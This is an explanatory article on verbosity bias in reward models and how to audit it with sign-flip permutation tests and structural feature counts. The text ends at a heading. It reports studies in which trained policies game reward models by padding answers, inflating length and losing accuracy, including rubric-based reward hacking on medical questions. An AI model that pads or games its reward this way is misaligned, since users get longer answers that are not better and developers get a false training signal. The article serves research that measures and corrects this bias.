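# Verbosity as a proxy for helpfulness in reward models, and how to test for it with sign-flip permutation tests

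## Reward models, preference pairs and what a verbosity preference is

A reward model scores a response to a prompt, and the score is meant to reflect how good people would judge the response to be. Developers use these scores mainly to train language models. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers also use the scores to pick the best of several responses and to compare finished systems.

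A verbosity preference is a reward model's tendency to score a long, elaborate or heavily formatted response above a short one with the same content. Many reward models make this systematic mistake. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) notes that it appeared in the earliest reward models for text and has persisted in later generations. A sign-flip permutation test can show whether a given reward model has this preference by comparing the observed result with what chance alone would produce.

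### From comparisons to scores

Reward models are trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected" by a person or another model. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labellers ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of four responses yields 6 pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so some 33,000 prompts produced far more comparisons. The team then took a language model with six billion parameters, removed the final layer, which produces next-word predictions, and trained the rest to output a single number. This design is still common. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a scalar head on top of a transformer, with the score usually read at the last token.

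The labels are fairly noisy opinions. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. A label also records which response won but not which quality decided it, and *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) treats this gap as a basic source of error. If the winning response was longer, more accurate and better organised than the other, the pair doesn't show which of those qualities decided the choice.

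The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the labels to the scores. It sets the probability that response $y_1$ beats response $y_2$, given prompt $x$, to

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the labels it saw become as probable as possible. For a pair with chosen response $y^+$ and rejected response $y^-$, the loss is

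$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

and the procedure minimises its average over all pairs. This amounts to logistic regression on reward differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it.

If the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0, the loss is 0.31. If the labeller had picked the other response, the loss would be 1.31 and the correction to the model would be nearly three times as strong. Any feature that helps predict the winner lowers the loss, whether or not the labeller cared about it, so length can come to affect the score.

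Adding 10 to both scores gives 12.0 and 11.0. The difference is still 1.0, so the probability is still 73% and the loss is unchanged. The added amount can also vary between prompts. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt imply the same preferences and lead to the same optimal language model. So a score of 12 for an answer about tax law and a score of 2 for an answer about boiling eggs do not show that the tax answer is better. Because the zero point is arbitrary, the InstructGPT team chose it so that answers written by labellers scored 0 on average.

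For this reason an audit works with the reward difference, which is the more verbose response's score minus the other's, for one pair of responses to one prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raising the difference from 1 to 2 raises the implied probability that the more verbose response is preferred from 73% to 88%. These probabilities hold only as far as the model fits, and *From Approximation to Emergence* calls it a local approximation whose merit is a simple loss.

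Some reward models have no scalar head. Developers may instead prompt or train a language model to compare two responses and give a verdict, or compute an implicit score from a language model trained directly on preferences. The logic of an audit still applies, but when a model returns only verdicts, the auditor has to count wins instead of averaging score differences.

### What the policy does with the score

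The policy is the language model that developers train to produce responses the reward model scores highly. In the standard formulation, which Rafailov and colleagues set out, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second penalizes the policy for drifting from a reference model, normally the same language model before this stage of training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, but it does not depend on whether the policy drifts towards better answers or longer ones.

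If the reward favors length, the policy learns to write longer responses. In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe the typical result: repeated statements, complex formatting and empty phrases that add tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) but no value. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), the average answer of the model Qwen3-8B on a chat benchmark grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens under GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that rates each response against others to the same prompt. When the researchers rescaled the reward to discourage padding, the same model's answers averaged 1,178 tokens. Its benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8, so better answers did not require the extra thousand tokens, at least on that benchmark.

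Developers correct for this problem. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes subtracting a penalty proportional to the length of the final answer to offset the reward model's preference for longer responses. To choose the size of such a penalty well, developers need to know how strong the preference is and whether it is a preference for length at all.

### Length, verbosity and information

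Length is a count of words or tokens. Verbosity means words or formatting beyond what the content of an answer needs. The two come apart easily. Take the question "At what temperature does water boil?" and these answers:

- **Short (9 words):** "Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius at sea level."
- **Padded (30 words):** "When considering the boiling point of water, it is important to note that, at sea level, water will begin to boil once it reaches a temperature of 100 degrees Celsius."
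- **Informative (30 words):** "Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius at sea level. At 3,000 metres it boils at about 90 degrees, so pasta and potatoes both take noticeably longer to cook up there."

Word count does not distinguish the padded answer from the informative one. A reward model that scores the padded answer above the short one has shown a verbosity preference on this pair, but a higher score for the informative answer may simply reflect the added fact about altitude. Whether that fact is useful depends on the question, and a reader who wanted only the number might call the second sentence verbose too. Formatting can also add verbosity with hardly any extra words, for example by putting the short answer in a single bullet point under a heading.

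Published tests do not always separate verbosity from added information. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite answers to be more verbose and found that the models under test preferred the verbose version 60.1% of the time. In their sample pair, the original answer is a ten-word sentence on the benefits of exercise. The verbose version is much longer, but it also adds facts, specifying aerobic exercise "for at least 30 minutes daily" and naming cortisol as the hormone behind stress. If many of their pairs are like this one, the 60.1% partly reflects a preference for information.

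### Association, effect and bias

"This reward model likes long answers" can mean several things, and each needs different evidence.

The weakest claim is that length and score are associated, meaning that the longer responses in some collection get higher scores. Checking this takes only a set of scored responses and their word counts, but an association doesn't show that the model rewards length. A reward model that scores only correctness might give 2 points for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If 80% of the long answers in the collection are right and 50% of the short ones are, the long answers average 1.6 points and the short ones 1.0, even though padding an answer would not change its score. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) make the same point about sentiment in *RATE*. If the negative texts in a dataset also contain more typos, comparing average scores mixes the effects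 of sentiment and typos, and can suggest a large response to sentiment in a model that ignores sentiment.

An effect is a claim about change: making an answer more verbose raises its score. Reber and colleagues define it as the average of

$$R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))$$

where $X$ is the prompt and $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are versions of one response with and without the attribute in question, identical in every other respect. Nobody ever has such perfect pairs, so an auditor has to approximate them by rewriting. The direction of the rewriting matters as well. Padding a concise answer and trimming a verbose one can move the score by quite different amounts, so an audit should report which of these it did.

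A reward model is biased towards a feature if the feature raises its score when it should not. An effect on the score does not establish bias by itself, because people may also like the more elaborate version. Bharadwaj and colleagues used human judgement as the standard. For each feature, they collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs, took the majority vote and counted how often the model disagreed with it. The difference between an effect and a bias is clearest for lists, where the models had a very strong preference but, by this standard, a modest bias. They preferred list-formatted answers in 89.5% of comparisons, but the reward models among them disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs, since people mostly preferred the lists too.

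Correctness is another possible standard. RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, takes a right and a wrong response to each prompt and presents both in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. In its "Easy" comparisons the right response has the more elaborate style, and in its "Hard" comparisons the wrong one does. An ordinary reward model that Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained as a baseline picked the right response in 87.6% of Easy comparisons and 42.4% of Hard ones, which is worse than chance. A model biased against elaboration would do better on Hard than on Easy.

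These standards can conflict. The guide for the people who judged InstructGPT's final outputs lists "Not giving overly long or rambling answers" among its examples of helpful behaviour, but human raters elsewhere often prefer longer answers. An auditor who claims bias has to name the standard and defend it, because the sign-flip test does not provide one.

### Null hypothesis and p-value

Scores can also change slightly for reasons unrelated to verbosity, such as a swapped word or a lost comma in a rewrite. Even if a reward model has no verbosity preference, its mean score difference over fifty pairs will almost never be exactly zero. The auditor therefore needs a way to judge whether the observed mean is larger than these incidental changes would produce.

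The null hypothesis is the assumption that there is no effect, which here means that making a response more verbose does not shift its score on average. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Suppose an auditor has ten unrelated pairs and the verbose version scores higher in nine. If neither version had an advantage, each pair would be a coin toss. Of the 1,024 equally likely sequences of ten tosses, 22 have at least nine heads or at least nine tails, so the p-value is about 0.021. The sign-flip test follows the same reasoning but also uses the size of each score difference.

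A p-value of 0.021 is not the probability that the model is indifferent to verbosity, and it does not measure how strong the preference is. With enough pairs, even a preference too small to matter will produce a tiny p-value. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore considers effect size as well. It tests whether disturbances such as typos or format changes lower a reward model's confidence in the better response, and declares the model unsuitable only when the p-value falls below a chosen level and the effect size (the mean difference divided by its standard deviation) exceeds a margin that the user sets. The paper gives no universal value for the margin. Its test checks only for a drop in confidence, which suits a question about damage. An audit of verbosity should usually test in both directions, because the model may have learned to penalize length.

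To audit a reward model, the auditor first chooses the model, a set of prompts like those the policy will meet, and the claim to test. If the claim is bias, they also choose a standard to compare the model's preference with. They count the words, list items and headings in responses, and build pairs that differ in verbosity and as little else as possible. The reward model scores both responses in each pair, and the auditor subtracts one score from the other. A sign-flip test on these differences gives the p-value, and their mean and spread give the effect size. The auditor then checks for conditions that make the test misleading, such as many pairs from the same prompt or many features tested at once, and compares the preference with the standard, if there is one. If the developers correct the reward model, the auditor repeats the procedure on pairs not used in the correction.

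## Why reward models come to score verbose answers as helpful

Reward models usually learn to prefer verbose answers from training data in which longer answers win more comparisons than shorter ones. Labellers who like long answers strengthen this preference, but it can arise without them.

### Longer answers win more comparisons

Comparing two answers properly takes time. A labeller with two explanations of a tax rule may be unable to check either, and may prefer the longer one because it looks more thorough. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, name this habit as a source of length bias, but they assume, without measuring it, that annotators have it.

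Label counts confirm that longer answers win more often, but they don't show why. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) counted the winners in three public datasets meant to teach helpfulness. The longer answer won 55.7% of the time in WebGPT, where people compared answers to open-ended questions, 59.6% in Stack, where the labels come from upvotes on technical questions, and 63.1% in RLCD, a set of conversations. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) found that the longer answer won in 58% of test pairs from a set of dialogues that people had labelled for the AI company Anthropic.

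RLCD has the highest figure, even though no person compared its answers. A language model wrote both answers in each pair from different prompts. For example, the prompt for the answer that would be labelled worse might include the words "generate unhelpful outputs". A model told to be unhelpful presumably writes less, so the link between length and label probably came from the prompts rather than from annotators favouring longer answers.

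Although these margins look small, always picking the longer answer in WebGPT would do almost as well as a trained reward model. It would be right 56% of the time, and the reward model that Singhal and colleagues trained on WebGPT was right in only 61.5% of new pairs.

### How length earns a weight

Suppose that labellers care only about helpfulness and ignore length completely. For each pair of answers, let $H$ be the difference in helpfulness and $L$ the difference in length, both scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and let $r$ be the correlation between them. The reward model has no direct access to $H$. It has a noisy reading

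$$M = H + \varepsilon$$

where the error $\varepsilon$ has variance $s$ and is unrelated to both $H$ and $L$. At $s=0$ the model recognises helpfulness perfectly, and at $s=1$ its errors vary as much as helpfulness itself.

The best linear prediction of helpfulness has the form $aM + bL$, with $a$ and $b$ chosen to make the average squared error as small as possible. Setting the derivatives of that error to zero gives two equations:

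$$a(1+s) + br = 1, \qquad ar + b = r$$

The second equation says that $b = r(1-a)$: the less the prediction relies on the noisy reading, the more it relies on length. Putting this into the first equation gives

$$a = \frac{1-r^2}{1+s-r^2}, \qquad b = \frac{rs}{1+s-r^2}$$

With $r=0.4$ and $s=1$, the weight on the reading is 0.46 and the weight on length is 0.22. With $s=0$, the weight on length is zero, because length adds no information when the model can recognise helpfulness. As $s$ increases, the reading gets worse and weight shifts to length. At $s=3$, the weights are 0.22 on the reading and 0.31 on length. The prediction approaches $rL$ as $s$ grows without limit, so the score then depends on length alone.

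The reward model learns to use length because it improves the predictions. At $s=1$, the average squared error is 0.50 with the reading alone and 0.46 with length added. But if someone pads an answer by one standard deviation of length without changing its content, the predicted helpfulness rises by 0.22 even though $H$ and $M$ stay the same. Length helps predict helpfulness in the data because longer answers there were more helpful on average, but it is a poor predictor for an answer that someone has lengthened on purpose.

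A correlation of 0.4 is realistic. If $H$ and $L$ are normally distributed and the more helpful answer always wins, the longer answer wins 63% of the time at $r=0.4$, as in RLCD. In WebGPT, the longer answer wins 55.7% of the time, which corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.18 and gives length a weight of 0.09 at $s=1$.

The linear example above is a simplification. A real reward model minimises the logistic loss on win-or-lose labels and may have no internal component that corresponds to a separate, noisy reading of helpfulness. Its score also need not rise linearly with length. Zhao and colleagues fitted a curve to one reward model's scores and found that the scores rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases dipped.

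Singhal and colleagues' observations during training fit the idea that reward models rely on length when they cannot judge content. Over several passes through the data, they recorded the difference between the model's scores for the two answers in each training pair. For most pairs the difference stayed close to zero, which suggests that the model learned little from them. Where the difference was large, the longer answer usually had the higher score. In the great majority of the model's confident mistakes, too, it had scored a long losing answer well above a short winning one. The researchers suspect that a small set of "easy" pairs, which length alone can sort, has an outsized influence on the result.

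Singhal and colleagues tested this by removing the imbalance from the data. They discarded pairs until the longer answer won as often as it lost at every size of length gap. They then trained new reward models on the remaining pairs, had each model score eight answers to the same prompt, and measured the correlation between score and length. On WebGPT the correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, which is little better than guessing. On Stack the correlation also vanished, but accuracy fell only from 70% to 61.9%, so the model had evidently learned something besides length. On RLCD the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. Balancing the pairs therefore doesn't guarantee that a reward model will ignore length.

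The researchers had more success with another change to the data, adding pairs that ranked an answer to the right question above an answer to an unrelated one. These pairs are unrelated to length and reward a model for attending to content. The correlation with length fell to 0.35 on WebGPT, 0.37 on Stack and 0.43 on RLCD, and accuracy stayed level or rose slightly. The extra pairs may have reduced the noise in the noisy reading from the illustration.

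Whether a reward model prefers longer or shorter answers depends on the labels it is trained on. When Singhal and colleagues trained one on judgements of harmlessness instead of helpfulness, its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, probably because a short refusal is often the most harmless reply. Some recent reward models penalize verbosity even when the aim is helpfulness.

### What the policy does with the weight

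Singhal and colleagues then trained policies against their reward models, using the seven-billion-parameter Llama model and PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. This is the standard procedure for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although only WebGPT's labels came from people hired to compare answers. The table shows the results alongside the properties of the data.

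| Singhal and colleagues | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| What decided the winner | Human labellers | Upvotes | The prompt behind each answer |
| Longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of score with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens per answer, before and after training | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
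| Share of the reward gain found at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

WebGPT's labels had the weakest correlation with length, but its reward model's scores had the strongest, and the policy's answers more than doubled in length.

To find the source of the higher scores, the researchers sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each band. A policy that had learned to write better answers of the same length would have scored higher within the bands. On WebGPT, gains within bands made up 2% of the total, and almost all the rest came from writing longer answers. Gains within bands made up a larger share on Stack, but answers there were already close to the maximum length when training began, so the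 policy had little room to lengthen them.

In their best-known experiment, they discarded the learned reward models altogether and rewarded length alone. The reward was

$$1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L^*} - 1\right|$$

which peaks when the answer reaches a target length $L^*$ of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Simulated judges, built from 12 differently configured OpenAI models, compared the resulting answers with those of the starting model on 500 prompts from each dataset. As the last two rows of the table show, the policies trained on length alone won about as often as the policies trained on learned rewards. By this measure, a word count had reproduced most of the benefit of RLHF.

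The simulated judges may simply have liked long answers too. The researchers partly checked this by sampling eight answers from the starting model and keeping the longest. On WebGPT these answers averaged 141 tokens, against 118 for the policy trained on length, but won only 48% of comparisons. On RLCD they were also longer than the length-trained policy's answers, and won 52%. Length alone was therefore not enough to win the judges' preference. The penalty for drifting from the reference model seems to have mattered, because when the researchers removed it, the length-trained policies wrote even longer answers on these two datasets and won only 53% and 51%. The researchers hypothesize that the penalty rules out easy ways of filling space, such as repetition, and leaves more descriptive writing as the way to reach the target. No human judges took part, so people might have seen a difference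 between the two kinds of policy that the simulated judges missed.

Tripling the usual penalty cut the average WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 120, still above the starting length of 100, and left RLCD answers about as long as before. Direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, also lengthened answers, from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT.

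Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in the same year. They trained reward models on Anthropic's dialogues and scored 4,000 outputs, and longer outputs tended to score higher. When they trained policies with PPO, average output length rose by 34% for a policy based on Alpaca, but only 7% for one based on LLaMA and 2% for one based on BLOOMZ. They then trained the reward model together with a much smaller one, meant to absorb the simple signal from length, and discarded the small one before training the policy. With this correction, the Alpaca policy's outputs grew by 14% instead of 34%. On a limited sample, human evaluators preferred the corrected policy's outputs to the ordinary policy's by 57.5% to 42.5%, with ties split evenly, so they evidently did not find the longer answers better.

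They also trained a policy to summarise posts, a task that calls for brevity. Without a penalty for drift, the policy's average summary was more than four times as long as with the penalty, and the policy won only 42% of comparisons judged by GPT-4.

### When models supply the labels or the reward

Human labels are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use language models to compare answers. This avoids human haste but may not remove the preference for length, because language models can also favour longer answers. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 for this bias. They had a smaller model write 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, such as a travel blog about Hawaii. GPT-4 compared pairs of these answers twice, with the order swapped, and the researchers counted a pair as a draw if it contradicted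 itself. GPT-4 tended to pick the longer answer, and almost always did so when the gap in length was large.

Since the longer blog posts may have been better, the researchers next compared GPT-4's choices with existing human labels on Anthropic's dialogues. They defined verbosity bias as

$$P(\text{error} \mid \text{people chose the shorter}) - P(\text{error} \mid \text{people chose the longer})$$

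where an error is any disagreement with the human label. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and the older GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. In other words, GPT-4's error rate was 33 percentage points higher when people had chosen the shorter answer.

Zero is too strict a baseline for this measure, because human labellers also favour longer answers and their labels contain noise. If two human labellers each picked the longer answer in 60% of pairs and agreed with each other 73% of the time, the agreement rate among InstructGPT's labellers, then measuring one against the other would show a "bias" of about 0.11, even though both favour length equally. GPT-4's figure is about three times that, so it probably did prefer longer answers more than people did. GPT-4 is now an old model, and its figure is weak evidence about current AI labellers.

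Evidence from 2026 suggests that newer kinds of model-made reward can also favor verbose answers. One popular method gives each prompt a rubric, a weighted list of criteria such as "Lists at least three symptoms of X." A language model checks a response against each criterion, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the response earns. This looks safer than a single overall score because every point has a stated reason. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model this way on medical questions, and its average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training.

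Rubrics may favor verbose answers because they mostly reward content. In a sample of almost 13,000 criteria, 90.2% of the weight went to things a response should contain, such as facts, disclaimers and formatting, and only 8.6% to avoiding errors or unwanted content. For example, a rubric might have ten equally weighted criteria, nine of which each require a piece of content. A new paragraph that supplies two missing pieces raises the reward by 0.2, while a false statement in that paragraph lowers it by at most 0.1. Padding that meets no criterion doesn't lower the reward unless the rubric forbids it.

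The policy's behaviour was consistent with these incentives. During training, the share of content criteria that responses met, by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria they met fell slightly. For a given prompt, longer responses met more content criteria (a correlation of 0.53), but length had no relation to the criteria about what to avoid. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that these correlations do not prove that the rubrics made responses longer. A training run with different criterion weights would be a better test.

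To test whether the longer responses were better, three strong language models compared the trained policy with the original one. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they were not. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 for overall quality. The model that checked responses against the rubric during training agreed with these judges on about 92% of criteria, so better checking alone would not have solved the problem.

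*How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency in a narrower task and controlled for it. Its policies wrote instructions for everyday goals in a fixed number of steps, and a judge model rewarded them for avoiding any failure that would stop the reader from reaching the goal. Without a control on length, the instructions grew to 1.34–1.53 times the length of the reference instructions, and benchmark scores rose sharply. Chang and colleagues regard those gains as inflated by length, so they added a second reward for staying close to the reference length, which kept the ratio at about 1.0. With this control, the share of instructions free of serious failures still rose from 30.3% to 43.5% for the smallest of three models, and by just over 10 points for each of the others. Two outside judges also found improvements, so the policies had become better at the task without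 writing longer instructions.

### The case for longer answers

There is a strong argument that much of the preference for length is correct, because giving more information usually takes more words. An answer that gives three possible causes of a fever, says how to tell them apart and names the one that needs a doctor will be longer than an answer that gives one cause, and most people asking would be right to prefer it. Zhao and colleagues, who built a method for removing length bias, say in their limitations that they doubt human preferences are entirely independent of length, since readers tend to rate a thorough explanation with evidence above a short, vague one, and users sometimes ask for detail outright. If they are right, a reward model whose scores had no correlation with length would be a worse guide to what people want.

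Saito and colleagues distinguish verbosity from gender and race, which a fair hiring decision should ignore. They argue that a judge of answers should take verbosity into account because it affects how useful an answer is.

Some of the evidence for length bias may also have another explanation. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT data, the reward model's accuracy fell almost to chance. They infer that it had learned little besides length, but length may have tracked the detail that labellers valued, in which case balancing removed much of what there was to learn. Similarly, some of the growth in length that Chang and colleagues saw may have come from information the reader needed, since their judge counts a missing cooking time or temperature as a serious failure.

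One pair of answers from Singhal and colleagues shows how hard it is to distinguish verbosity from helpfulness. The question was which mixture a strong magnet will separate. Before training, the policy gave a short, wrong answer, paper cups and plastic cups. After training, it correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, but added a paragraph of explanation that included the false claim that a magnetic force between the two metals pushes them apart. The longer answer should be preferred because its first six words are correct, but a reward model trained on such pairs could just as easily learn to reward the added paragraph.

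The information account explains very well why longer answers win comparisons, but it does not justify giving length a weight of its own. In the linear illustration, length gets a weight whenever the model's estimate of helpfulness is noisy, even if the correlation $r$ comes entirely from useful information and the labellers are always right. A model that could recognise the information would reward it directly and would not need the word count. A reward model trained on people's choices can therefore be wrong to prefer a padded answer even if those people were right to prefer the longer answers in the dataset.

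How much of the preference for length is useful and how much is error varies between models. Zhao and colleagues' ordinary reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B agreed with people on 80.7% of pairs where people had chosen the longer answer and 56.9% of pairs where they had chosen the shorter. For their Gemma2-9B model, the figures were 80.9% and 47.6%, the second of which is worse than chance. We would expect some gap even from a sensible model that uses length as a clue. But if length had given the models much information they could not get elsewhere, removing its influence should have made them clearly less accurate. After the correction, overall accuracy went from 70.1% to 69.8% for the Qwen model and from 66.4% to 67.3% for the Gemma model.

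Zhao and colleagues also used each version of the Qwen reward model to label pairs for training a policy. With the corrected version's labels, the policy's answers were 30% shorter (757 characters instead of 1,089) and beat the starting model's answers 67.3% of the time instead of 61.7%. GPT-4 was the judge, and if it still had the bias toward long answers that Saito and colleagues measured, that bias would have counted against the shorter ones.

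## Extracting structural features from responses

Before testing whether a reward model prefers verbose responses, an auditor has to measure how the two responses in each pair differ. Structural features are counts made without judging content. Each measures a response's size, formatting, or redundancy, meaning how much the response repeats itself.

The list below is enough for most audits. Its formatting rules are written for Markdown, the plain-text notation most language models use to format their answers. A `#` at the start of a line marks a heading, and `**` on both sides of a phrase makes it bold.

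| Feature | Measures | Counting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | Size | Every character, including spaces and line breaks |
| Words | Size | Runs of non-space characters that contain a letter or digit |
| Tokens | Size | Pieces that the reward model's own tokeniser produces |
| Sentences | Size | Full stops, question marks and exclamation marks followed by a space, a line break or the end |
| Paragraphs | Formatting | Blocks of text with a blank line between them |
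| List items | Formatting | Lines that start with `-`, `*`, `•` or a number and full stop, then a space |
| Headings | Formatting | Lines that start with one to six `#`, then a space |
| Bold spans | Formatting | Stretches of text between an opening and a closing `**` |
| Code blocks | Formatting | Stretches of text between two lines of three backticks |
| Distinct-word share | Redundancy | Different words divided by all words, ignoring case and punctuation |
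| Compression ratio | Redundancy | Size after compression divided by size before |

### A short and a padded answer

Suppose a user asks, "How often should I water a cactus?" The short answer is "Water it every two weeks in summer and once a month in winter." The padded answer gives the same advice twice, with a heading, a list and an introduction. With its Markdown visible, it reads:

    ## Watering Your Cactus

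    Great question! How often you should water a cactus depends on the season.

    - **Summer:** In summer, water your cactus every two weeks.
    - **Winter:** In winter, water your cactus once a month.

    In short, water your cactus every two weeks in summer and once a month in winter.

The next table gives each feature's value for both answers and the difference, padded minus short. Tokenisers vary, so here each word and each punctuation mark or symbol counts as one token. Compression ratios are computed with zlib, a common compression program, and given to one decimal place.

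| Feature | Short | Padded | Raw difference | Log difference | Normalised difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 62 | 300 | 238 | 1.58 | 0.66 |
| Words | 13 | 50 | 37 | 1.35 | 0.59 |
| Tokens | 14 | 72 | 58 | 1.64 | 0.67 |
| Sentences | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1.61 | 0.67 |
| Paragraphs | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1.39 | 0.60 |
| List items | 0 | 2 | 2 | undefined | 1.00 |
| Headings | 0 | 1 | 1 | undefined | 1.00 |
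| Bold spans | 0 | 2 | 2 | undefined | 1.00 |
| Code blocks | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 by convention |
| Distinct-word share | 0.92 | 0.50 | −0.42 | – | – |
| Compression ratio | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.4 | – | – |

### Raw, logarithmic and normalised differences

If the verbose response has a count of $a$ and the other has $b$, the raw difference is $a-b$, the log difference is $\ln(a/b)$ and the normalised difference is

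$$\frac{a-b}{a+b}$$

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (2024), used the normalised form to study votes on a website where people compare two language models' answers. They point out that answers of 500 and 520 tokens are about equally long, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ greatly in length, although the raw difference is 20 tokens in both cases. The normalised differences are 0.02 and 0.33, and the log differences are 0.04 and 0.69.

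The log and normalised forms always put pairs in the same order, because

$$\frac{a-b}{a+b} = \tanh\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{a}{b}\right)$$

The normalised difference is about half the log difference when the responses are similar in length. It levels off at 1 when their lengths are very unequal, so a few extreme pairs cannot dominate an analysis.

Raw differences suit formatting counts, which are often zero, and also suit questions about a fixed rate, such as how many points the score rises per 100 extra words. Log differences suit measures of size when doubling a response matters about as much at 50 words as at 500. Zhao and colleagues found that one reward model's scores flattened above about 100 tokens, which is a reason to try log differences. The normalised form suits data with some zeros or very large gaps, but it measures formatting poorly because one list item against none gives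 1.00, the same as twenty against none. Distinct-word share and compression ratio are already ratios, so plain subtraction is enough.

### Counting errors and how to spot them

Most counting errors come from rules that work on ordinary prose but fail on other kinds of text. Sorting the responses by each feature and reading the twenty with the highest counts will expose many of these errors.

Tokenisers differ most in how they split symbols. If the tokeniser in the example treated `##` and `**` as single tokens, the padded answer would have 67 tokens instead of 72, while the short one would still have 14. A token count from the wrong tokeniser therefore partly reflects formatting as well as size. This error shows up as a gap between two tokenisers' counts that grows with the amount of Markdown or code. Word counts vary too. Wang and colleagues, whose *Patterning in Practice* has a similar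 feature list, count every run of non-space characters as a word. Their method would give the padded answer 53 words because it includes the heading marker and the two hyphens.

Chat-template text is the markup that tells a model where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Leaving it in the responses inflates their length. If it adds 20 tokens to each cactus answer, the raw difference is still 58, but the normalised difference drops from 0.67 to 0.46. The distortion is worse when only some responses contain the markup, as in the rejected answers that Wang and colleagues reproduce from one part of a public preference dataset. A minimum length well above zero, or the same odd string in many responses, is a sign that the markup was left in.

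Rules for detecting list items can count other lines as bullets. If a rule doesn't require a space after the hyphen or asterisk, it counts lines that start with "-5 degrees" or with bold text, which opens with asterisks. A rule that requires the space still counts a signature such as "- Anna" or a line of algebra such as "- 3x + 2". The usual sign of this error is a surprisingly high bullet count in mathematical answers.

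Counting `**` markers instead of bold spans doubles the result, so the padded answer's count is 4 instead of 2. If nearly every count in the data is even, the rule is probably counting markers. Doubling leaves correlations unchanged but halves any estimate of points per bold span. Counting the gaps between paragraphs instead of the paragraphs gives 3 for the padded answer and 0 for the short one. The raw difference is still 3, but the normalised difference rises from 0.60 to 1.00.

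Code in a response can be mistaken for formatting. A Python comment starts with `#` and looks like a heading, while the expression `x**2 + y**2` contains what looks like a bold span. Long answers with dozens of headings and hardly any sentences are a warning sign of this error. It can be fixed by counting the code blocks, removing them, and then applying the other rules to the remaining text.

The distinct-word share falls as a response gets longer, even without padding, because each new word is more likely to repeat an earlier one. The first 13 words of the padded answer include 12 different ones, a share of 0.92, the same as in the short answer. Comparing stretches of equal length removes this effect but can also hide real repetition. The last 13 words of the padded answer also have a share of 0.92, because the answer repeats words from one part to another rather than within each part.

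Compression has a similar problem. A compressor shortens text by replacing repeated strings with references to earlier ones, and a text of 62 characters contains almost nothing to replace. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) therefore compares only documents of similar length. In its data, text by language models became more compressible as it got longer, while human text did not. The ratio is also defined in two opposite ways. *Ranking LLMs by compression* (2024) divides the original length by the compressed length, so a higher value in that paper means more redundancy. High compressibility does not always mean padding. *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?* (2026) notes that compression captures predictability whatever its origin, and a table of similar but necessary entries is also predictable.

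### Features that move together

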